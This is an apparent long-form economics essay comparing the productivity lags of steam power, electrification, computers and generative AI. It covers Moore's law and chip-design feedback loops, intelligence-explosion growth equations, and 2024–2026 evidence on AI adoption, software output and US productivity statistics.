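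Suppose that near a power plant, output per worker grows by 30% in an industry that uses a lot of power and by 15% in one that uses little. Far from any power plant, the figures are 24% and 20%. The gap is 15 points near the plant and 4 points far from one, so the estimated effect of cheap electricity is 11 points.

The actual effect was about 4% by 1900 and 11% by 1920, comparing an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. It stayed at about 11% until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, as most earlier researchers had, the gains did not appear until 1930. Factories near hydroelectric plants benefited early, but these factories were too few to affect the national figures.

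Factories near cheap power also changed how they worked. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, those in industries that used a lot of power had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a greater variety of occupations. Cheaper energy alone would probably not have raised output per worker by 11%, because power was a small cost for most factories, though a larger one in these industries. So reorganisation seems to have been important, as David and Devine thought, but it took much less time than David and Wright supposed. Fiszbein and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was that electricity was expensive or unavailable.

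Cheap power may have attracted new companies, which had no old factories to replace. In that case, the early gains would fit David and Wright's account quite well. Fiszbein and colleagues found no sign that the number of factories grew faster in the industries and places that benefited most. But their figures are for whole industries, so they cannot rule out that new factories replaced old ones without changing the total.

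Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Better-run companies may have been quicker to buy motors, so electricity may not explain all of the difference.

David and Wright agree that supply mattered, and their dates give some support to Fiszbein and colleagues. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, and manufacturing productivity began to rise rapidly after 1919. If reorganising a factory usually took decades, the surge should have come later. Old buildings and machines probably delayed many companies, but much of the 40-year lag seems to have been the time it took to bring cheap power to most of the country's factories.

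## Computers that help design computers: a feedback loop that did not speed up the economy

Engineers have used computers to design new chips since the 1970s, whereas a better steam engine did not make the next one much easier to design. The number of transistors on a chip grew very fast for about fifty years, but at a roughly constant rate, which chip makers maintained only by spending far more on research. Machines that help to design their successors therefore do not always make growth accelerate.

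### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip against the year. According to Brooks in *The End of Moore's Law*, he had only four real data points: 8 components in 1962, 16 in 1963, 32 in 1964 and 64 in 1965. Moore correctly predicted that the number would keep doubling every year until 1975, when it would reach about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling about every two years, and people now call both versions Moore's law.

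Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon using patterns of light. To fit twice as many components into the same area, they must shrink each one to about 71% of its former length and width, which takes more precise equipment and purer materials. After 25 doublings, each component is about 5,800 times smaller in each direction, and 33.5 million times as many fit on the chip. Components still work at that size because a digital signal only has to represent "yes" or "no", and a much weaker signal can do that. Brooks thinks the process is ending because the parts are now so small that they can hardly shrink any further.

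Moore's law also gave the industry a timetable. Memory makers, for example, knew when customers would expect the next chip. This eased the forecasting problem between chip makers and their customers that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

Nordhaus reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. He probably means that a dollar bought about 53% more computing each year, which is a fall in cost of about 35%. If the cost itself had fallen by 53% a year, computing would have become about 10²⁴ times cheaper, far more than his chart shows. With a 35% annual fall, a dollar bought roughly 50 trillion times as much computing in 2014 as in 1940.

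### Designing chips on computers

Early chip designers worked at drafting tables and cut the pattern for each layer out of coloured film, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002). That became impractical as chips grew. In *VLSI Design Methodology*, Lattin (1979) expected chips with well over 100,000 transistors by 1982, and estimated that designing one would take 60 person-years with Intel's methods at the time. Factories would soon be able to make chips too complex to design in the time available.

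Software removed much of this work. In the 1980s Intel and the University of California, Berkeley, developed one of the first industrial systems based on synthesis, in which an engineer describes what a circuit should do and a program works out which components to connect. The rest of the industry later adopted the approach, according to *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016). Intel needed synthesis because each generation of processors had about four times as many transistors as the one before.

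Simulation was just as important. Before a factory makes a chip, engineers run a model of it on existing computers and check whether it gives the right answers. They can fix a mistake in the model by editing a file, while fixing one in a finished chip may require making the chip again. Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* describes how Intel searched for errors in a design that reused almost nothing from its earlier processors. Intel then went from the first finished design to a chip ready to ship in ten months, a company record for a new design of that type.

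So each generation of chips gave engineers faster machines for designing and testing the next. By 1999 Intel was using more than 100 programs to design and test a microprocessor, Spirakis wrote in *Designing for Success* (1999). But he warned that the complexity of chips was growing more than twice as fast as the industry's ability to design them. Companies had to make up the difference with more engineers.

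### Eighteen times the research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much more research it took to sustain Moore's law. It adds up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. This estimate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

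If progress were proportional to effort, a research workforce of the 1971 size would by 2014 have been making progress at one-eighteenth of the actual rate. A doubling would then have taken

2 years × 18 = 36 years

The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* gives a range from 8 to 352. The lowest figure counts only the part of each company's spending that its patents suggest went into semiconductors, and it would make the doubling time 16 years. The highest covers only Intel and its competitor AMD. It is a poor guide to the whole industry because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so almost any later budget would be many times larger.

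The 18-fold rise happened even though engineers had better computers. Without those computers, they would presumably have needed even more people. The feedback therefore helped, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that the rising cost of research must have contributed to the recent slowdown in computing power. But *Draft for comment*, a reply to Bloom and colleagues, argues that progress need not stagnate just because ideas get harder to find. Chips kept improving for four decades while research on them became less productive, so the reply is right that progress can continue as ideas get harder to find, at least while companies keep increasing their spending.

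### When feedback makes progress accelerate

Economists describe this with a research equation:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, in this case the number of transistors on a chip, *S* is research effort, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Research on chips became 6.8% less productive each year while the number of transistors grew by 35%, so

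*β* = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

Each doubling therefore made the next one need about 15% more research, because 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

This 15% combines two opposing effects. Ideas got harder to find, and better tools made each researcher more productive. If *d* is the difficulty before any help from tools, *k* is the help, and *N* is the number of researchers, the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N* × *A*^(*k* − *d*)

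With a fixed number of researchers, growth accelerates if *k* is greater than *d*, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if *k* is smaller. Recent papers on AI usually express this as a ratio, *r*, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the "returns to research effort" in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In this simple version, *r* is *k* / *d*, so progress accelerates only while *r* is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same threshold and also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

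As an invented example, suppose each doubling needs 30% more research than the one before, the first doubling takes two years, and the number of researchers stays the same.

| Increase in each researcher's output per doubling, thanks to better tools | Time the eleventh doubling takes |
|---|---|
| None | 28 years |
| 13% | 8 years |
| 30% | 2 years |
| 40% | 1 year |

With a 13% increase, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before (1.30 / 1.13 ≈ 1.15), which matches the record for chips. Progress still slows, but the tools help a great deal. Without them, the eleventh doubling would take 28 years. With a 40% increase, each doubling takes only 93% as long as the one before, so any number of later doublings would fit into 28 years. This is impossible in practice because something else would run out first, such as room to make components smaller.

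Progress in chips avoided this slowdown because the number of researchers kept rising. In the research equation, growth stays constant if research effort grows at *β* times the growth rate of technology. With *β* at 0.2 and technology growing 35% a year, effort has to grow 7% a year, which is about what the industry managed. It could afford this because sales of better chips paid for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of financing as a second feedback loop, alongside the one in which technology improves research directly. Chips had both loops, which together produced steady growth. But an industry whose research effort grows by 7% a year takes a rising share of the world's engineers, and it can't do so forever.

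### Why the rest of the economy did not speed up

Chip design still needed people at many steps, such as deciding what a chip should do, choosing its overall structure, and working out why a simulation had failed. Suppose a design takes 100 weeks, half of it on work that software can do and half on work that only people can do. If the software became infinitely fast, the design would still take 50 weeks. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) proves a stricter result for AI research, and the mathematics would apply equally to chips. If computing is a poor substitute for the other things research needs, more computing can't make progress accelerate unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to make progress accelerate.

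Manufacturing also takes time. Engineers can use a better program the day it is ready, but a better chip needs new equipment and sometimes a new factory. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

Even very rapid progress in chips would have had a limited effect on other industries, because chips were a small part of their costs. If a bakery spends 1% of its budget on computing and the price of computing falls by 35% a year, the bakery saves 0.35% of its costs in the first year and about 0.23% in the second. Even if computing became free, the bakery would save only 1% in total unless it found new uses for computers. Nordhaus similarly notes that consumers cannot eat what their iPhones produce, and that every industry still needs labour, energy and materials. His tests for a singularity therefore focus mainly on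 how far computing can replace those other inputs.

Research in the rest of the economy also seems to have much steeper diminishing returns. In their working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimate *β* at more than 3 for the US economy as a whole, compared with 0.2 for chips. Doubling the country's total factor productivity would thus make further growth at least eight times harder (2³ = 8), and tools that made researchers 15% more productive would hardly matter.

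The contrast depends partly on how we measure progress. A chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful to most buyers. If we measured progress by how finely manufacturers can print, which improves only half as fast as the number of transistors, *β* for chips would be about 0.4. That is still far below 3, but we should not put much weight on the exact size of the gap.

### AI in chip design

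Chan and colleagues mention chip design as an earlier feedback loop and argue that AI might produce a stronger one because it could replace people in a growing share of research. AI already does some chip design. It has been most useful on well-structured problems whose answers a program can reliably score, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

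The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that learns by trial and error how to arrange the parts of a chip. Google has used its layouts in three generations of its own AI chips, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls them superhuman. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, disputes this. He told the journalist Halper that AlphaChip was slower than commercial software and an older method called simulated annealing. He also says nobody can reproduce the original results without Google's private data, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Google rejects the criticism. Its continued use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but not that another method would have done worse.

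More recent figures come from Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run AI models. OpenAI (2026) reported that the design took nine months from start to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models had sped up parts of the work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a figure of about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team.

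Either period is very short for an advanced chip, but AI was responsible for only part of the speed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "massive area reductions" after its models reworked components that engineers had already optimised. By OpenAI's measurements, which Shan and colleagues give, AI assistance made the matrix engine, which multiplies large tables of numbers, 10% smaller, and another group of arithmetic units 8% smaller. When Moore's law held at a doubling every two years, manufacturers gained the equivalent of a 10% reduction across the whole chip about every four months.

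The time saved was also modest. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), which draws on a later interview with Brockman, reports that the models took weeks off the schedule by searching for better settings within a framework that engineers had set up. If AI saved four weeks, for example, it shortened a nine-month design by about a tenth.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño first results* reports that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it was compared with. Shan and colleagues thought Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be a fairer comparison, though Jalapeño also did more work per watt than the best published results for Rubin. But these results reflect the whole design, including the engineers' decision to simplify how data moves around the chip, so they don't measure AI's contribution.

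OpenAI sent the design to the factory in November 2025, but Shan and colleagues don't expect most of the chips until late 2027. The project will have taken more than three years from the first hiring to mass production, so saving four weeks would shorten it by only 2% or 3%.

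## Generative AI since 2022: fast adoption, small measured effects

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, has spread through American workplaces faster than computers did. Most people who use it at work do so for only a small part of the week, and its effect on national productivity was still small in 2026. Output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but Federal Reserve economists have attributed little of the increase to AI in several studies.

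### Three starting dates

Like the microchip, AI has more than one plausible starting date. Deep learning, in which a program with many layers of simple calculating units learns from examples, became prominent in 2012, when such a program won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

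| Starting event | Years to December 2026 | Year when the microprocessor was the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning wins the image contest, 2012 | 14 | 1985 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 1980 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 1975 |

The microprocessor had no visible effect on US productivity at any of these ages. ChatGPT is probably the closest match to the 4004, because both were available to people outside the companies that made them. But the programming site GitHub had launched Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, five months before ChatGPT.

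The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, quoted by 高 (2026) in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*, said that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the economy in their first five years. If he is right, we can infer little about the eventual size of AI's effect from a small one four years after ChatGPT.

### Faster than the personal computer

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI tools by late 2024, and that these tools had spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at a comparable stage. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated in 2024 that generative AI was spreading through workplaces only about as fast as computers had after the release of the IBM PC, a comparison also cited in World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean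 for the labour market?*

AI adoption has since pulled ahead. In Bick's later surveys, reported in Mint, the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% in late 2024 to 41% in November 2025.

| Years after release | Workers using a computer at work (IBM PC, 1981) | Workers using generative AI at work (ChatGPT, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 31% |
| 3 | 25% | 41% |
| 8 | 37% | – |

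Computers took until about 1991 to reach 41% of workers, ten years after the IBM PC came out. Even these figures overstate how fast the PC spread, because many of the 25% of workers who used computers in 1984 were probably using terminals connected to larger machines.

Most people already owned a phone or computer that could run AI, which helped it spread. People often first used computers at work, but Bloom found that they use AI more outside work than on the job.

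Estimates of the share of firms using AI vary widely. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on a paper by Federal Reserve staff, gives about 20% from a Census Bureau survey and 58% to 78% from other studies, and attributes the gap to differences in questions, samples and weighting. Most firms are small, so a survey that counts every firm equally will give a low figure. But size can't explain the whole gap, because even among businesses with more than 250 employees the Census figure was only about 30%. The consultancy McKinsey found that 88% of the mostly large firms it surveyed had used AI in at least one part of the business. A firm where one marketing assistant drafts emails with a chatbot might well answer yes to one survey and no to the other.

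### How much people use it

Bick estimates that American workers spent 4.1% of their working hours using generative AI in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. In early 2026, only about 10% of workers used it at work every day. Firms tend to use it in a few departments, such as IT and marketing, and relatively little in research and development. According to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilot projects, and some had given up. Microelectronics was similarly widespread but lightly used in British factories in 1983.

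Use is growing quickly, though. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, examined OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organisations. The amount of text the system produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had signed up by June 2025 it grew almost fourfold, so existing customers accounted for about half of the increase:

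(4 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 50%

More text doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, since the answers may simply have become longer.

The hours can be turned into a rough estimate of productivity. Studies of real workplaces have found average gains of 15% to 30% on the work people do with AI, according to a review that Mint cites. Multiplying these gains by the increase in hours gives

(5.7% − 4.1%) × 15% to 30% ≈ 0.24% to 0.48%

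Mint estimates that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over a year, but considers this almost certainly too generous. The calculation assumes that workers use all the time they save productively, and that nobody spends extra time fixing bad output. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed asked workers how many hours AI saved them, and estimated that it had raised labour productivity by as much as 1.3% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, according to Gulf Times. That is about 0.4 points a year.

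Sichel estimated that computers and software added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. The AI figures come from very different methods, and people may overestimate the time AI saves them. But if those figures are even roughly right, AI is already contributing about as much as computers did in the late 1980s, when their contribution was too small to notice in the national figures.

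### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Roughly 70% of firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. A version that Yotzov and colleagues released in February 2026 puts the share reporting no effect at over 80%.

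These answers rule out large effects at most firms, but not small ones. If AI saved a company 1% of its working time, its managers would struggle to distinguish the gain from the usual variation in orders and staffing. There is also some evidence that employees use AI without their managers' knowledge.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. The executives' productivity forecast works out to a little under half a percentage point a year, which is noticeable but smaller than the rise of about one point in US productivity growth during the computer revival after 1995.

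A later American survey was more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that executives reported productivity gains, which seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. But measured gains were smaller than executives perceived, which is a reason for caution about any survey that relies on people's impressions. Analysts at Goldman Sachs reported gains of about 30% in two uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*.

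### Investment has come first

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, while the effects on productivity appear small so far. In 2025, companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界. Based on projects announced by May 2026, spending could exceed $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, or more than 2% of US output.

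About half of this money goes on imports, especially high-tech equipment. When an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import, so the purchase adds nothing to US output. Construction also depends on equipment that can take years to get. The wait for some gas turbines, which generate electricity, has grown from two years to more than five.

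The boom has pushed some prices up. Prices for a group of consumer products that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3% a year for three years. In the late 1990s, by contrast, rapidly falling prices encouraged firms to buy more computers. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, expects supply to catch up and thinks AI will raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*.

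Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

Effects on employment are also small overall, but there are signs of an effect among young people. One study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and workers in less exposed ones. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. Computers likewise changed clerical work well before they raised national productivity.

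### Did productivity take off in 2025?

Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the gains had already begun to appear. He said that US productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that firms were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* that not everyone was convinced.

The argument drew on an unusual combination of steady growth and weak hiring in 2025, when the economy grew by 2.2% and employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then lowered its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

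The economist Carl Benedikt Frey came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), he pointed out that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but that a San Francisco Fed measure rose by only 0.2% over the year. He described it as labour productivity without the effect of running people and machines harder. But the bank's index measures total factor productivity, as the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* explains. The measures are related roughly as follows:

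growth of output per hour = effect of more equipment and skills per hour + effect of using people and machines harder + adjusted growth of total factor productivity

Brynjolfsson was looking at the left-hand side of the equation, and Frey seems to have been looking at the last term on the right. Both can be correct if most of the growth came from the other two terms. Federal Reserve research suggests that it did, with increased investment and heavier use of equipment and labour accounting for much of the recent improvement, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026).

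Frey's measure, total factor productivity, can miss part of what AI contributes, because it excludes gains from giving workers more information technology. In the late 1990s, American firms gained 0.46 percentage points a year that way. But total factor productivity growth also rose by about 0.7 points in those years, and nothing similar was visible at the end of 2025. This is especially a problem for the claim of a harvest phase, when the J-curve implies that measured productivity should overstate true productivity. Weak total factor productivity fits better with firms still investing.

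Later data don't show a turning point in 2025 either. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives the annual figures and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the others, both from the official release of November 2026.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007–19 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
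| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Output per hour grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, and slightly more slowly in the following year. Quarterly figures are too erratic to be conclusive. Quartz (2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised down from 0.8%. The rate was 3.6% in the third quarter.

Comparisons between industries offer slightly stronger evidence that AI raises productivity. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries with more AI, and Bick was surprised by how clear the link already was. But a small set of industries produced most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the overall shift. Industries that were already doing well may also have adopted AI sooner.

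Mint points out that immigration policy also tightened at the same time, which reduced the number of workers in farming and construction. Output per worker is relatively low in those industries, so employing fewer people there raises the national average even if nobody becomes more productive.

### From more code to more software

Frey expects AI's effect to be smaller than the computer's because someone has to check what AI produces. Unlike a spreadsheet doing arithmetic, a chatbot can make things up, such as a legal citation. He calls the time spent checking a "verification tax" and cites a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date, and newer studies of programmers find that they write much more code with AI.

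The increases shrink as code moves towards a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. Tools that complete lines of code increased commits, the batches of changes that developers save, by about 40%. Adding AI agents that work alongside the developer raised the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own raised it to 180%.

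| Stage of work | Output with all three kinds of AI tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human work is 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, which are invented here for simplicity, the relationship for a single stage would be

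output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and any further increase in code adds almost nothing. This limit rises only if people do more of the remaining work or AI takes over some of it.

The number of new applications rose in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra applications may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

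*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such business. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, with unlimited use of AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

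Buying the tools did not quickly double output. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, kept rising with use, and doubled only after about nine months. Engineers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the typical pull request grew. The gain was about 44% in codebases started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Old code may be holding programmers back, much as old buildings held back the owners of factories with shafts and belts, but the newer codebases also use more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference.

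The company ran into Frey's verification problem and dealt with it largely by automating the checks. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, but that measure could miss faults that take longer to appear. Nobody measured how much the additional code was worth to customers.

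### Manufacturers that adopted AI earlier

Manufacturers were using other kinds of AI before ChatGPT. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, based on a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. The share was far lower when adjusted for how intensively plants used AI.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared data from 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity at plants that adopted AI fell at first and improved later. Uncounted investment doesn't explain all of the early loss. The study also found that plants accumulated more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff while they adjusted, and that their profitability fell. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", and that established firms had particular difficulty with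 the changes it required.

Plants that adopted AI early and got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. A manager deciding whether to adopt AI can't count on getting through those losses, so the successful plants' average gain overstates what a typical adopter should expect. Generative AI may cause smaller early losses in offices, since a law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions doesn't need to install robots, but the later gains may also be smaller if the firm leaves the rest of its work unchanged.

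## What made the lags long or short

Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity growth, mostly because the early versions cost too much or did too little for most people to want them. The wait for better or cheaper versions seems to have shortened for newer technologies. Firms also needed years to reorganise, and there is much less evidence that they now do this faster.

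In the table below, an invention is in wide use once it supplies half of factory power or half of American workers use it. For steam, the threshold is half of the power from steam and water together.

| Technology | Counted from | Years to wide use | Years to a rise in productivity growth | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 118 | about 140 | Early engines burned too much coal |
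| Steam, Britain | Watt's engine, devised in 1765 | 65 | about 85 | Early engines burned too much coal |
| Electric power, US | First power station, 1882 | 37 | 40–50 | Cheap power was scarce, and old factories still worked |
| Computers, US | Transistor, 1947 | 50 | 48 | Computers were a tiny part of firms' capital |
| Computers, US | Microprocessor, 1971 | 26 | 24 | Computers were a tiny part of firms' capital |
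| Generative AI, US | ChatGPT, 2022 | 41% of workers after 3 years | No clear effect after 4 years | Most people use it lightly and must check its work |

The productivity lags for steam and electricity come from Edquist and Henrekson, who also give a lag of 40–50 years for computing. They count from the transistor, because later electronics grew out of it, to the late 1990s. By that count, computing was no faster than electricity. Counting from the microprocessor in 1971 shortens the lag by 24 years, which makes computing about twice as fast as electricity.

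Steam's lag also depends on where we start counting. Edquist and Henrekson point out that steam took only 20 to 40 years to affect productivity if we start with the high-pressure engine. But any lag will look short if we start with the version that finally worked, because we leave out the years people spent getting it to work. If we count AI's lag from ChatGPT, we assume that it was the version that mattered, which nobody can know yet.

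With both electricity and the microprocessor, productivity growth rose around when the technology reached half of its eventual users, so most of the delay was the time it took to spread. AI may not follow this pattern, because counts of its users can include someone who asks a chatbot one question a week. Such counts are a weaker measure of how much work AI does than electric motors' share of factory power was for motors.

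### Computing's early contribution

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) uses growth accounting to compare all three older technologies. Computing here includes software and communication equipment.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) | Share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
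| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 only | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing, US | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computing, US | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Computing, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

The figures for electricity imply that it added about 0.35 points a year between 1899 and 1919:

(30 × 0.56 − 10 × 0.98) / 20 ≈ 0.35

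Computing added twice as much between 1974 and 1990 as electricity did in the period starting in 1899. The computing period began three years after the 4004 went on sale, while the electricity period began 17 years after Edison opened his New York power station. By this measure the computer had a quick effect, even in the years when economists were puzzled that it didn't show up in the statistics.

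The comparison is biased partly because American statisticians adjust for quality, which raises computing's measured contribution. Using British price data, Crafts estimated that without these adjustments, computing would have contributed about 0.5 points in 1974–90. That is close to electricity's average for 1899–1929, but still above electricity's contribution before 1919.

Spillovers account for 0.7 of the 0.98 points in the large figure for electricity in the 1920s. Crafts based them on David and Wright's comparison of industries, which implied that electric motors had added 2.4 points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing, then about 30% of the economy. Bakker and colleagues later estimated only about 1.4 points, which would reduce electricity's total to roughly 0.7. Crafts counted no spillovers for computing because nobody had managed to measure any.

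A more serious problem with crediting the microprocessor is that many of the computers in use in 1974 did not contain one. Computer hardware, including the gains from making it more efficiently, accounted for 0.46 of the 0.69 points, and some of that came from mainframes. The figures show that computing contributed a lot before 1995, but not how much of that contribution came from the 4004 and its successors.

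Computing's contribution to growth was hard to see partly because it barely changed for years, and a technology that adds the same amount every year doesn't make growth speed up. The contribution rose by 0.10 points between 1974–90 and 1991–95, and then by 1.07 points in the late 1990s. The 24-year lag measures the time until that jump, which came long after computers had begun adding to growth.

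### Hundreds of technologies instead of three

Three technologies are too few to establish a trend, but Comin and Hobijn studied 15 across 166 countries and found that newer ones arrived sooner after their invention. The average lag was 45 years. In a 2008 draft, they found that lags had been shrinking throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before computers. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explained 18%.

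Records rarely show when a technology first reached a country, so researchers inferred the date from the shape of its growth. Use of a new technology usually rises steeply at first and then levels off. If growth in telephone use is still slowing sharply in one country but has become steady in another, telephones probably arrived later in the first. The method needs data from the early years, when the curve is still bending.

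*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the earlier analysis to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The estimates were plausible and precise for only 65% of the country-technology pairs. The average lag was 42 years, but lags varied widely.
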